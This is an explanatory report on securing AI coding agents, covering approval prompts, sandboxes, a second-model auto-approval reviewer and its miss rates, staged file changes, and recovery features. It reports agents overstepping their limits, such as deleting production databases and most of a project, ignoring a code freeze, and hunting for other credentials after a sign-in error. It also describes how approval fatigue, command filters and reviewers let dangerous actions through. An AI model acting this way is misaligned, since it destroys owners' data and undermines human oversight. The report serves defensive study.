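An investigator looking into an agent's action needs the text that was in its prompt at the time. Mrityunjay Gautam, head of security at the grocery delivery company Instacart, says that logs can show what an agent is doing but that its context window "remains a black box". He is quoted in *AI agents are the new insider threat*, published by Okta, which sells identity management. The software that runs the agent can save the full conversation with each action. This would help a great deal, but the company would then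 need to protect any passwords in the saved text.

Investigators also can't easily find out whether an odd command was part of somebody's work if the agent that ran it has no owner. Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), a survey commissioned by the agent-security company Zenity, found that only 15% of organisations had a defined owner for more than three-quarters of their agents. The most common answer was that between 26% and 50% of agents had one.

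Closer monitoring also has legal limits. In the survey that Pogorelec reports, 46% of respondents named privacy, legal and compliance rules as a barrier to detecting insider incidents, making it the most common barrier. A full record of an agent's work for an employee also shows in detail what the employee does.

### The dropped tables that caused no harm

A company can see a dangerous command in its logs without recognising the danger. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes such a case at an unnamed organisation. Three developers on one team had turned off their agents' approval prompts to work faster. Their development environments also contained credentials that gave access to the live service's production databases.

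During ordinary debugging, two of the agents sent production systems DROP TABLE commands, which delete a database table and everything in it. In both cases, the developer had recently created the table as temporary working space and intended to rebuild it. A review confirmed that the actions matched the intended work and that the company had lost no production data. The company didn't treat either command as a security incident because its rules excluded authorised actions that did no harm.

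That conclusion was reasonable for each command, but it left the developers' agents able to delete any table the credentials covered. No control would have distinguished a temporary table from a customer table before the command ran. The commands were harmless because of the tables the agents happened to choose, and a different task could have led them to choose others.

Salomon and colleagues explain the danger as a gap between an agent's mandate and its effective authority. The mandate is what the agent is supposed to do, judged from evidence such as the user's instructions, work tickets and company policy. Effective authority is what the agent can actually cause with its tools, credentials and network access, after allowing for any controls that would stop it. If M is the set of effects within the mandate and E is the set of effects the agent can cause, the excess is

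E \ M

which means everything in E that isn't in M. Deleting the temporary table was in both sets. Deleting the customer table was in E but not in M, and it never appeared in a log because no agent had done it yet.

A rule that looks for particular commands gives limited protection. An alert for DROP TABLE would miss an agent that empties a table with another command or uses the same access to change a server. An analyst who receives an alert may also judge only that action and close the case, leaving the agent's access unchanged.

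An agent's mandate is often unclear. A developer who asks an agent to fix a bug may not have thought about whether it should touch the live database. When the mandate doesn't settle whether an action was allowed, Salomon and colleagues suggest recording the action as "unknown" and having a person review it, because treating it as a violation would assume an intention that nobody expressed.

They also argue that security teams should keep a record of the gap itself, which they call an agentic posture vulnerability. The record would list the affected agents and credentials, what the agents could do and who is responsible for fixing the gap. It would stay open until the team had narrowed the access, added a missing check or formally accepted the risk. The team would then test the affected agents again, since the problem could remain even if no further DROP TABLE commands appeared.

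The title of their paper refers to CVE numbers, the public identifiers for flaws in particular products. Security scanners use them to find software that needs an update. When the tables were dropped, every product may have worked as designed, so there would be no number to search for and no update to install. PocketOS had a similar gap from the moment its token with excessive permissions was stored in a file the agent could read. A review of the company's tokens could have found the gap before the deletion, whereas an alert on destructive commands would at best have come during it.

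The idea is sensible, but the evidence for it is one anonymised case whose records are confidential. Salomon and colleagues work for Bluebear Security, which develops security technology for coding agents. They say that the case doesn't show how common such gaps are, and they present the benefits of their records as hypotheses for others to test. Because most local agents can do more than their task requires, a company could also end up with a record for almost every developer. The definition limits this by requiring a "consequential" effect, but deciding what counts as consequential takes judgement.

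### How long organisations take to detect an incident

In several 2026 surveys, companies answered questions about how quickly they detect and stop incidents involving agents. Security vendors paid for all the surveys in the table. Akeyless' *Two-Thirds of Enterprises Suspect AI Agents Have Already Accessed Unauthorized Data* and Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* each present results from the vendor's own survey, and Pogorelec's figures come from a survey by the security company Trellix.

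| Source | Who paid | What the survey found |
|---|---|---|
| Pogorelec | Trellix | About 7 hours to detect an insider incident and another 8 to respond |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Zenity | Detection and response take five hours or longer at 58% of organisations |
| Akeyless | Akeyless | An average of 14 hours to detect a compromised agent and nearly a week to contain and remedy the incident |
| Okta | Okta | 26% of companies can revoke a rogue agent's access within minutes, and 55% can revoke an agent's access within hours |

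The surveys covered different things, which may explain why the response takes 8 hours in one and nearly a week in another. Trellix asked 600 heads of security about all incidents involving insiders, whether employees or agents. On average, AI or other autonomous systems accounted for 28% of these incidents, and people caused the rest. The seven hours are therefore mostly the time companies take to notice what people have done. Akeyless asked 400 IT and security leaders specifically about compromised agents. However, its *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the 14 hours as what organisations "estimate", and a manager's estimate is weaker evidence than the times recorded in an incident log.

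An average can also hide very slow cases. Suppose a company has 100 incidents, detects 99 of them in one hour each and takes 54 days, or 1,296 hours, to find the last one. Its average is

(99 × 1 + 1,296) / 100 ≈ 14 hours

which matches the figure from Akeyless, although no incident took anything like 14 hours. Incidents that nobody ever detects have no detection time and drop out of the average entirely. The surveys are therefore least informative about silent thefts, where slow discovery matters most.

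The survey sponsors all sell products that promise faster detection or tighter control, so they benefit from alarming figures. Still, detection and response commonly took hours across the surveys. This is plausible because many companies know little about their agents. In the Trellix survey, 63% said they couldn't see well enough how employees used AI tools, and 79% said AI made insider incidents slower and more complicated to investigate. In a 2026 poll by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, 56% of respondents didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident.

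Detection within hours cannot prevent a deletion that takes seconds, but it can interrupt an attack that unfolds in stages. The Binance thieves, for example, emptied the wallets nine days after taking control of two developers' systems. If the company had detected the first step within 14 hours, it would have had more than a week to cancel the right credentials before the theft.

### Leaked secrets that still work years later

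Finding a leak limits the damage only if someone then revokes the secret. GitGuardian retested leaked secrets that it had confirmed as valid in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and more than 64% in January 2026.

Using the rounded figures, the share that survived the last of those years is

0.64 / 0.70 ≈ 0.91

so owners cancelled only about 9% of the remaining secrets in twelve months. If that rate continued, half of the secrets that worked in January 2026 would still work more than seven years later. The actual rate could change, but the figures give no sign that owners are catching up with old leaks.

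GitGuardian's figures cover leaked secrets in general, most of which probably have nothing to do with agents. Some of the keys that still work may give access to very little, such as an abandoned test account. But agents add to the leaks through saved commands, configuration files and logs, and there is no obvious reason why owners would cancel those secrets faster. A developer who doesn't know that an approval prompt saved a password to disk has no reason to change the password.

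Companies may also leave working secrets alone because changing one can break every program that uses it, and nobody has a complete list of those programs. ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates*, reporting on a 2026 survey by the security training organisation SANS, says businesses leave keys with high privileges unchanged for months or years.

GitGuardian warns that companies miss 46% of critical secrets if they decide which leaks to fix first only by testing whether the secrets still work. The password for an internal database, for instance, may work only from inside the company's network. A test from outside would fail, even though an agent or an intruder on that network could use the password.

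In the Akeyless survey, 61% of organisations had cancelled or replaced an agent's credentials because they suspected exposure. This is consistent with GitGuardian's figures, because an organisation counts towards the 61% if it has replaced even one credential, and it can respond only to exposures it suspects. Even a known exposure can continue after an attempted fix, as happened when Cline's developers deleted the wrong token.

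## Approval, confinement and undo as limits on damage

Owners often notice the damage an agent causes too late, so the most useful safeguards prevent the damage or keep it reversible. A harness can require a person to approve each action, send the action to an automatic reviewer, or confine the agent to certain files. A file system or cloud service can also delay an agent's changes so that someone can still cancel them.

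### Approval prompts

An approval prompt is in principle a very strong safeguard, because a person who knows the business can refuse any action. But in 80 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the user had let the harness approve actions automatically. In 31, the prompt contained too little information for the user to make an informed choice.

Automatic approval is largely a response to approval fatigue. A long session can produce hundreds of prompts, nearly all for harmless actions, and people who have approved dozens of them tend to approve the next without reading it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. However, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks.

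Most of the actions deserve approval, so the 97% doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on a coding task in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

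Owners might do better than these testers, who had no data of their own to lose. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, and the planted commands were easier to recognise than many real hazards. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that people make poor reviewers, since it sells an agent that works longer without them. Even so, the decline over a session is hard to explain except by fatigue.

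Even users who read approval prompts carefully see only the command, not its effect. Approving a one-line request to run a project's setup script allows whatever the script contains. Long commands are no easier to judge. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, Codex wrapped simple file edits in error checks, and its longest command was 330 characters. Choosing "don't ask again" for such a command creates a rule that is either too broad to be safe or too specific to apply again.

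### Command filters and sandboxes

Command filters need no attention from the user, but they check a command's text, which is a poor guide to what the command will do. Differently worded commands can have the same effect, and a command's effect can depend on the files around it. Zhong and colleagues found this weakness in 52 reports, even though some harnesses have more than a hundred filter rules and thousands of lines of code to apply them.

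A sandbox restricts a command however it is worded, but its boundary is hard to set because legitimate work often needs something outside it. Zhong and colleagues describe sandboxes that blocked test suites, project builds and access to graphics processors. Many harnesses then offer to rerun the failed command without the sandbox. After enough offers, some users turn the sandbox off.

Strict limits can prevent an agent from completing routine tasks or add steps to them. On a set of routine file tasks, Gemini CLI completed only 55% of those involving files outside the project folder, mostly because its built-in policy blocked access. Claude Code, which asked the user instead, completed 97%. Codex completed all of them, but it often ran a command inside its sandbox, failed, asked for permission and ran the command again.

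A sandbox does not protect the files inside it from the agent. The agent needs permission to change the project's files to do its job, and the same permission lets it delete them. If the sandbox contains a password that the agent needs, the agent can also leak it. Forty-one of the 290 reports involved a sandbox that was too tight for the work, too loose to prevent the harm, or both.

Temporary exceptions can outlast the task that required them. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

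### Automatic review by a second model

Instead of constantly asking the user for approval, Anthropic's auto mode has a second model decide whether an action may go ahead. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This prevents a persuasive but mistaken explanation from influencing the decision, and it keeps text planted in a web page away from the reviewer. But the reviewer may not see where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, for example, the reviewer can't check whether the agent looked the job up or invented it.

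The review has two stages. A quick check gives a yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same information again, reasoning more carefully. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, compared with 0.4% for the full process.

The extra reasoning also let through a larger share of dangerous actions. Anthropic tested the reviewer on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The quick check missed 6.6% of them and the full process missed 17%, or about 9 cases. With so few cases, the true rate for the full process could be anywhere from 9% to 30% (the 95% Wilson range). In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. A request to "clean up" some work, for instance, doesn't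 clearly permit the agent to overwrite the work's history.

One action Anthropic wants the reviewer to block is searching files for another credential after a sign-in error instead of asking the user, which closely resembles the PocketOS incident. However, file edits inside the project folder skip the reviewer, on the assumption that the user can reverse them with version control. That assumption is reasonable for code saved in version control but risky for anything the user hasn't saved that way.

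When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. If it is running without a user interface, it ends the session.

In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). It blocked 800 that the human testers had approved, while the testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. From these figures, requiring both to agree would have stopped

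937 + 6 = 943 of 1,053 commands, or 89.6%

so a tired human reviewer would have added less than one percentage point of protection.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups of sessions may have involved different work, and a model graded the harm.

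An outside company, Trajectory Labs, also made 720 prompt-injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But even with all approval prompts switched off, the attacks succeeded against recent Claude models only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode's reviewer had almost nothing to prevent.

### Staging changes with YoloFS

Approval prompts, filters and automatic reviewers all depend on predicting what a command will do. Staging avoids this by letting the command run but keeping its changes separate from the real data until a person accepts them. YoloFS, a file system built by Zhong and colleagues, does this for agents on Linux computers. (The staging environment at PocketOS was a different thing, used for testing software.)

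YoloFS sits between the agent and the ordinary file system. If B is the collection of real files and S the collection of staged changes, an agent that opens the file at location p gets

view(p) = S(p) if S has an entry for p, and B(p) otherwise

An entry in S may hold a new version of the file or a note that the agent has deleted it. The agent therefore works as if its changes were real, and later commands build on earlier ones. YoloFS applies S to B if the user accepts the session, or discards S and leaves B unchanged if the user rejects it. The agent can't accept its own changes.

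After each command, YoloFS also takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted. If the list looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another method without the user's help, because none of the changes are final yet.

Version control systems such as Git offer something similar for code, but they track only chosen files in a project. Users often exclude very large files and files that contain passwords. Git also stores its history in an ordinary folder, which an agent can delete along with the rest of the project. YoloFS covers every file that the agent's commands can reach.

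Staging can't undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS controls reading separately. The user can allow or forbid access to a location, make it read-only, or have YoloFS ask for permission first. When a command tries to open a file that needs permission, YoloFS pauses the command and shows the user the file's location, the operation and the program's name. The user's answer can become a rule for that location that applies to any command.

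### A build with a malicious dependency

Zhong and colleagues illustrate the design with a malicious package whose build script reads the user's SSH key and changes the command-line settings.

With YoloFS, the agent starts the build without asking the user for permission. When the script tries to open the SSH key, YoloFS pauses the script and asks the user whether to let it read the file. A build has no obvious need for the key, so the user refuses. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS denies access.

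The script then changes the command-line settings, but the change goes into the staging area and the real settings stay the same. When the build ends, the agent receives a report of the blocked read and the staged change. It recognises the attack, returns to the snapshot from before the build, and tries again with a different package. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes and accepts or rejects them.

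This illustration assumes sensible choices by both the user and the agent. If the user allowed the read, the key would leak. If the user had allowed free access to the project folder, a key stored there might leak without the user being asked, because YoloFS doesn't control what a program sends over the network.

### How well YoloFS worked in tests

Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive side effect. For example, one project's code-checking tool deleted source files, and another's formatting script deleted documentation. In some projects the agent could have found the problem by reading a short script. In others, several scripts called one another, or the program came without readable code.

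Without YoloFS, Claude Code avoided the damage in only one of the 11 tasks, where it examined the program's contents and asked the user before running it. Codex asked for permission in all 11, but its prompts showed the command but not its hidden effect, so a user would have had little reason to refuse.

With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and reversed it in 8 of the 11 tasks, without being told to look for destructive changes. In the other three, it saw the changes but considered them normal. For example, one deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, and Claude Code took this to be part of deployment. The real files were still safe in all three, because the changes were waiting for the user's decision.

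The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a deleted file stood out in the agent's list of changes. In a large project, a build may change thousands of files, which could hide one bad deletion. The researchers didn't test whether people would catch the three remaining cases. A user who accepts the final list of changes without reading it would lose the same data as one who approves every prompt, though one review per session should cause less fatigue than hundreds of prompts.

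Another 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting one file, tested whether YoloFS interferes with ordinary work. Claude Code completed 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it. With YoloFS, the user had to step in 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9, and never for tasks inside the project folder. Codex, whose sandbox asks before making exceptions, also needed 0.4 interruptions per task and completed every task, so such a sandbox can be just as convenient. However, the sandbox doesn't show a command's effects or hold them back.

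YoloFS added little delay. In a test based on real work on the Linux kernel, it was about as fast as the ordinary file system until the end, when accepting more than 100,000 changed files took an extra 3.5 seconds.

### What staging cannot undo

YoloFS stages changes to files on the user's computer. It can't undo a sent email, a payment or a change to a record on someone else's server, because these take effect outside the computer as soon as the request arrives. At PocketOS, the agent deleted the database through a request to Railway. YoloFS could at most have asked the user for permission before the agent opened the file containing the token, and only if that file was in a location that needed permission.

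Some remote actions can also wait for approval. An email program can save a draft for the user to send, and a shop can collect refunds in a list for someone to approve. This works only if the service supports it and the agent has no other credential that lets it act immediately. For all other remote actions, protection depends on how the service handles a request it has already accepted.

### Delayed deletion at Railway

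Railway extended its 48-hour recovery window to deletions made through its API because an agent had used a token to delete a production database, according to Railway's *Changelog #0288* (1 May 2026). A recovery window has to cover every way of deleting data, including the API, since that is the one agents usually use.

According to Abdelwahab, Railway also now delays the deletion of a volume's backups. Railway's own agent holds destructive operations for the user to review, and its newer connection for outside agents uses short-lived tokens that cover only the projects the user selects. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong part of a permitted project, so Abdelwahab's claim that the connection's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

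An administrator can cancel a deletion by following a link that Railway sends by email. According to a support reply in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, the volume is frozen until they do. The data survive, but any website that relies on them presumably stays broken until someone reads the email and follows the link.

Delayed deletion can also cause confusion. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a Railway customer, meirelon, saw a deleted volume still listed, concluded that the deletion had failed and kept repeating the command. An agent could easily make the same mistake.

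The main limitation of a delay on deleting a volume is that it doesn't protect against changes to the data inside. An agent with access to a database on the volume can still empty a table or overwrite every price, and recovering from that requires an earlier copy of the data.

### Backups and production credentials at Replit

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's credentials can't delete or change it. Railway's offsite disaster backups meet this condition, but customers depend on Railway to restore them. A company can avoid that dependence by keeping its own backup in a separate account and never storing that account's credential on a computer where an agent runs.

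Replit keeps a continuous history of each live database. According to its documentation, the history covers seven days by default, and users can restore the database to any second in that period. Unlike Railway's window, this is long enough to cover a mistake that staff notice only after a weekend.

Restoring an entire database also removes good data that arrived after the mistake. If a business takes 20 bookings an hour and discovers the damage after six hours, restoring the database to the moment before the mistake would remove about 120 genuine bookings. Replit warns that users can't return to the newer data after a restore. It lets them inspect the old data first without changing anything, so they can try to work out what they would lose.

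Replit's larger change was to prevent its agent from modifying live data. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* quotes a post from 20 July 2025 in which chief executive Amjad Masad called the SaaStr deletion "unacceptable" and announced an automatic separation between development and production databases. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can edit the development database but not the production one, and it reads live data through a read-only copy. Changes to the structure of the live database take effect only when a person publishes the application and approves them, and Replit flags any that could remove data.

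This is much stronger than the code freeze Lemkin ordered, because it works even if the model ignores its instructions. But it took time to reach every customer. Some older applications that began as copies of others still shared a database with the original until Replit shut down the last of these databases on 8 June 2026, nearly 11 months after Masad's announcement. Replit also tells users to check whether their application uses a database they connected themselves. If the agent can reach the password for such a database, the original danger could return. Read-only access protects data from changes but doesn't keep customers' details out of the agent's prompt.

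Other organisations can apply the same principle without Replit's tools. Salomon and colleagues recommend that the team whose agents dropped production tables make production access read-only by default, grant extra rights temporarily when a task needs them, and require separate authorisation before any change to the structure of a live database. These limits cause delays in emergencies, when a developer may need those rights quickly. Organisations with a credential vault still need this separation, because a vault doesn't reduce what a key can do.

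If every copy is gone, the owner can only seek compensation. Hua and colleagues propose that companies offering agents deposit money in advance and pay it out automatically when records show that an agent broke a specified promise. Their system detected a violation in 63.6% of the test runs that contained one, and in 79.8% when agents kept clearer records of what users had authorised. A payment might cover rebuilding a database, but it wouldn't bring back the photographs in the Cowork case.

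### ROGUE-AI's comparison of defences

Wang and colleagues added defences to 62 of their ROGUE-AI replications. The defences came from the original incident reports or from vendors' fixes. For 25 of the replications, the researchers also tested whether the defence still worked when the harmful action took a different form. The table combines the results for all five models.

| Defence | Runs with harm in the main tests | Runs with harm after adaptation |
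|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Checks on tool calls, such as lists of permitted actions, limited credentials and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Data-flow tracking | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |

Data-flow tracking records where each piece of information came from and restricts where it may go. For example, it can keep a private file's text from reaching an outside address, however the agent words the request. It did better against adapted attacks than did checks that matched the form of an action. But it mainly helps against leaks and injected instructions, and would do little for an owner whose agent deletes the wrong folder.

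The rows cover different replications, so the table isn't a strict ranking. The zero for confirmation depends on a simulated user, a program that approved only actions the task had asked for and never got tired or distracted. It shows what approval could achieve if applied consistently, but Anthropic's human testers refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands.

Even an attentive person may share the agent's mistake. In the Cowork incident, a user who had asked for tidy folders would probably have approved deleting the originals after the agent copied them, not knowing the copies were empty.

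Requiring confirmation can also stop useful work. GPT-5.6-luna completed the user's task in 7 of 27 runs with confirmation (26%), compared with 94 of 234 undefended runs (40%) and 18 of 27 runs with data-flow tracking (67%). Wang and colleagues suggest that, with confirmation, the model sometimes stopped to wait for an answer, or that the simulated user refused a step the task needed.

The other four models each completed a larger share of tasks with confirmation than without any defence. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, completed 21 of 27 (78%) with confirmation and 154 of 234 (66%) without. Across all five models, agents completed 88 of 135 tasks (65%) with confirmation and 645 of 1,186 (54%) without. The confirmed runs may have involved easier tasks, so these figures don't show that confirmation helps agents finish their work, but they suggest that the large drop for GPT-5.6-luna depends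 on how that model handles a request for approval.

### When a person should still decide

According to Doolpa's *CISA, NSA and Five Eyes Allies Release First Joint Agentic AI Security* (2026), official 2026 guidance from six agencies, published by the Australian Signals Directorate, calls for human approval before irreversible operations such as payments, data deletion and infrastructure changes. TinyFish, an agent vendor, quotes the guidance's advice to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until methods for securing and testing agents mature.

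Anthropic's position on approval prompts overlaps considerably with that of Wang and colleagues, who recommend a person's approval for destructive commands and payments. Anthropic argues against asking people about every command, but it still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems. It says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review there.

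The evidence on fatigue supports this division, because people refuse fewer dangerous commands as the prompts add up. Each unnecessary prompt makes them more likely to approve a dangerous command later. An automatic reviewer can handle the routine actions, where a missed error usually does little harm. But if the 17% miss rate held, an organisation whose agents overstepped ten times a year could expect the reviewer to let one or two of those actions through. That may be acceptable for files with a recent backup but unacceptable for the only copy of a company's customer database.

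Showing fewer prompts won't be enough, since even the testers who saw the dangerous command early usually approved it. Salomon and colleagues warn that badly placed approvals become "click-through theater". A useful approval request would state the action's effect in plain words, for example that it will delete the live bookings database and that the latest backup is three months old. Agents in the ROGUE-AI tests did less harm when a warning stated the consequence, though nobody has tested whether people respond the same way.

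The harness is often the wrong place to ask for approval, because it may lack information about what a request will do on the service that receives it. Railway's servers, by contrast, could detect that the PocketOS volume was in use and identify which backups depended on it. A cloud service could therefore hold such a deletion until an administrator confirms it through a separate sign-in that the agent can't use. Confirming this rare operation would take an administrator a minute or two, but the requirement would also block automated systems that delete old resources every night. Those systems could use a credential that works only on temporary resources.

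Actions that someone can reliably undo need less approval, so better recovery also reduces the number of approval prompts. A company with tested backups and a week-long recovery window can let an agent reorganise its test data without asking anyone. It can't do the same with payments or messages to customers, because it can cancel those only during a delay before they are sent.
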